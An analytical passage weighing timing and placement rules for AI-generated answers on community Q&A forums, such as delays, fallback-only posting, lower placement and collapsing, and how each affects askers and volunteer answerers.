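Stack Overflow's AI chat tool already puts human answers first. It shows existing answers from the Stack Exchange network, and then the AI "fill[s] in any knowledge gaps", according to Stack Overflow's *stackoverflow ai* (2025). This may send readers to volunteers' work, but the tool is separate from the public threads, so it doesn't test whether people would write more new answers if AI answers came after human ones in those threads.

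The simplest way to hold back an AI answer is a fixed delay. A volunteer who opens a new question during the delay can still be the first to answer, so the delay mainly interrupts the second step of the displacement argument, in which answerers lose their audience and recognition. It also gives people time to ask why the asker wants to do something before an AI answers the question as written.

Ma and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how delaying AI answers would affect askers. In their communities, about 17 of every 100 questions had an accepted answer within eight hours, and over 70% of all accepted answers arrived in that time. An eight-hour delay would therefore give volunteers the first try at most of the questions they were ever going to solve, but about 83 of every 100 askers would still have no accepted answer when it ended. (Some would have a useful answer that they hadn't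 accepted.) Waiting a full day would add few human solutions, because at most seven more questions in every 100 would get an accepted answer after the first eight hours.

Microsoft's First Answer replies within seconds, so delaying it by eight hours would be a drastic change. Many askers would go to a chatbot in the meantime, and if it solved the problem they might never return to the thread. The delay could then protect volunteers from competition with the forum's own AI but still lose the asker to an outside chatbot. It would matter less to people who have already tried a chatbot, since they are probably not waiting for another AI answer.

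Volunteers would also know that the AI answer was coming, so some might leave dull questions for the AI. Those askers would then wait eight hours for no benefit.

### Showing it only if nobody replies

A forum could post an AI answer only if nobody has responded by a set deadline. This would protect volunteers' recognition better than a fixed delay, because the forum would never add an AI answer beside a volunteer's. Askers who get help from a person would only lose the speed of an instant reply, but the others would have to wait until the deadline.

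It is hard to decide what should count as a reply. If any reply stops the AI from answering, an asker who gets one careless sentence could be worse off than one who gets no reply. If only an accepted answer stops it, the AI will often post below good answers that askers forgot to accept. A request for more detail should probably pause the AI's waiting period, since the AI would be guessing at the same missing detail.

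This rule would also give the AI the questions that people couldn't or wouldn't answer, as Answer Assistant did. Its mistakes on those questions would be hard to spot, and the experts who could spot them would already have skipped the questions. Of all the timing rules, this one most needs a human check before publication.

### Placing it below human answers

Askers lose almost nothing when AI answers go below human ones, because the AI answer can still appear within seconds. But a new question has no human answers yet, so the first volunteer to arrive would see the same thing as under AI-first placement. This rule therefore does little to stop people from deciding that they aren't needed.

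Placing the AI's answer below human answers would do more once a person has replied. The volunteer's answer would move to the top, which restores some of the recognition lost in the second step. Later readers would also be less likely to stop at the AI's answer, just as Google users seemed less likely to stop at an AI Overview lower on the page. But a fixed order could keep a wrong human answer above a correct AI one. Letting votes reorder the answers after a few days would reduce that risk.

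### Collapsing it until someone opens it

A collapsed AI answer is available immediately, but people have to click to read it. This targets the first step, in which people stop at whatever appears by default. In BIT's experiment, the AI had less influence when people could choose whether to consult it.

If the AI answer were collapsed, askers would probably still click to open it, as most people in the film experiments did. Volunteers who know the subject have less reason to look, so collapsing the answer might give askers quick help while letting volunteers consider the question without seeing the AI answer first. A prominent label saying that an AI answer exists could undermine this by making the question look already answered. The site could show the label only to the asker at first.

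Hiding the answer weakens the third step, the inspection of answers. Experts who don't open the answer can't object to it, and the asker may already be following bad advice. A forum could limit the harm by showing the answer to everyone after a day, or as soon as the asker accepts it, so that others can check what the asker relied on.

Ma and colleagues suggest sorting questions instead of answers. Simple questions would carry a label such as "open for AIGC" (AI-generated content), and only people would answer complex or personal ones. Askers with simple questions wouldn't have to wait for an answer. But someone must choose the label before anyone has answered, and a question that looks simple may rest on a misunderstanding that only an experienced helper would notice.

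Some of Pang and colleagues' interviewees suggested posting an AI answer in the community only after it had helped someone. A person who got a useful reply from a chatbot could agree to share it, and the AI would add it to a related thread with a label, or start a new one. The asker wouldn't have to wait, and others could correct an answer that would otherwise have stayed private. Two problems also came up in the interviews. A full transcript might expose sensitive details, and it would be unclear who should get credit.
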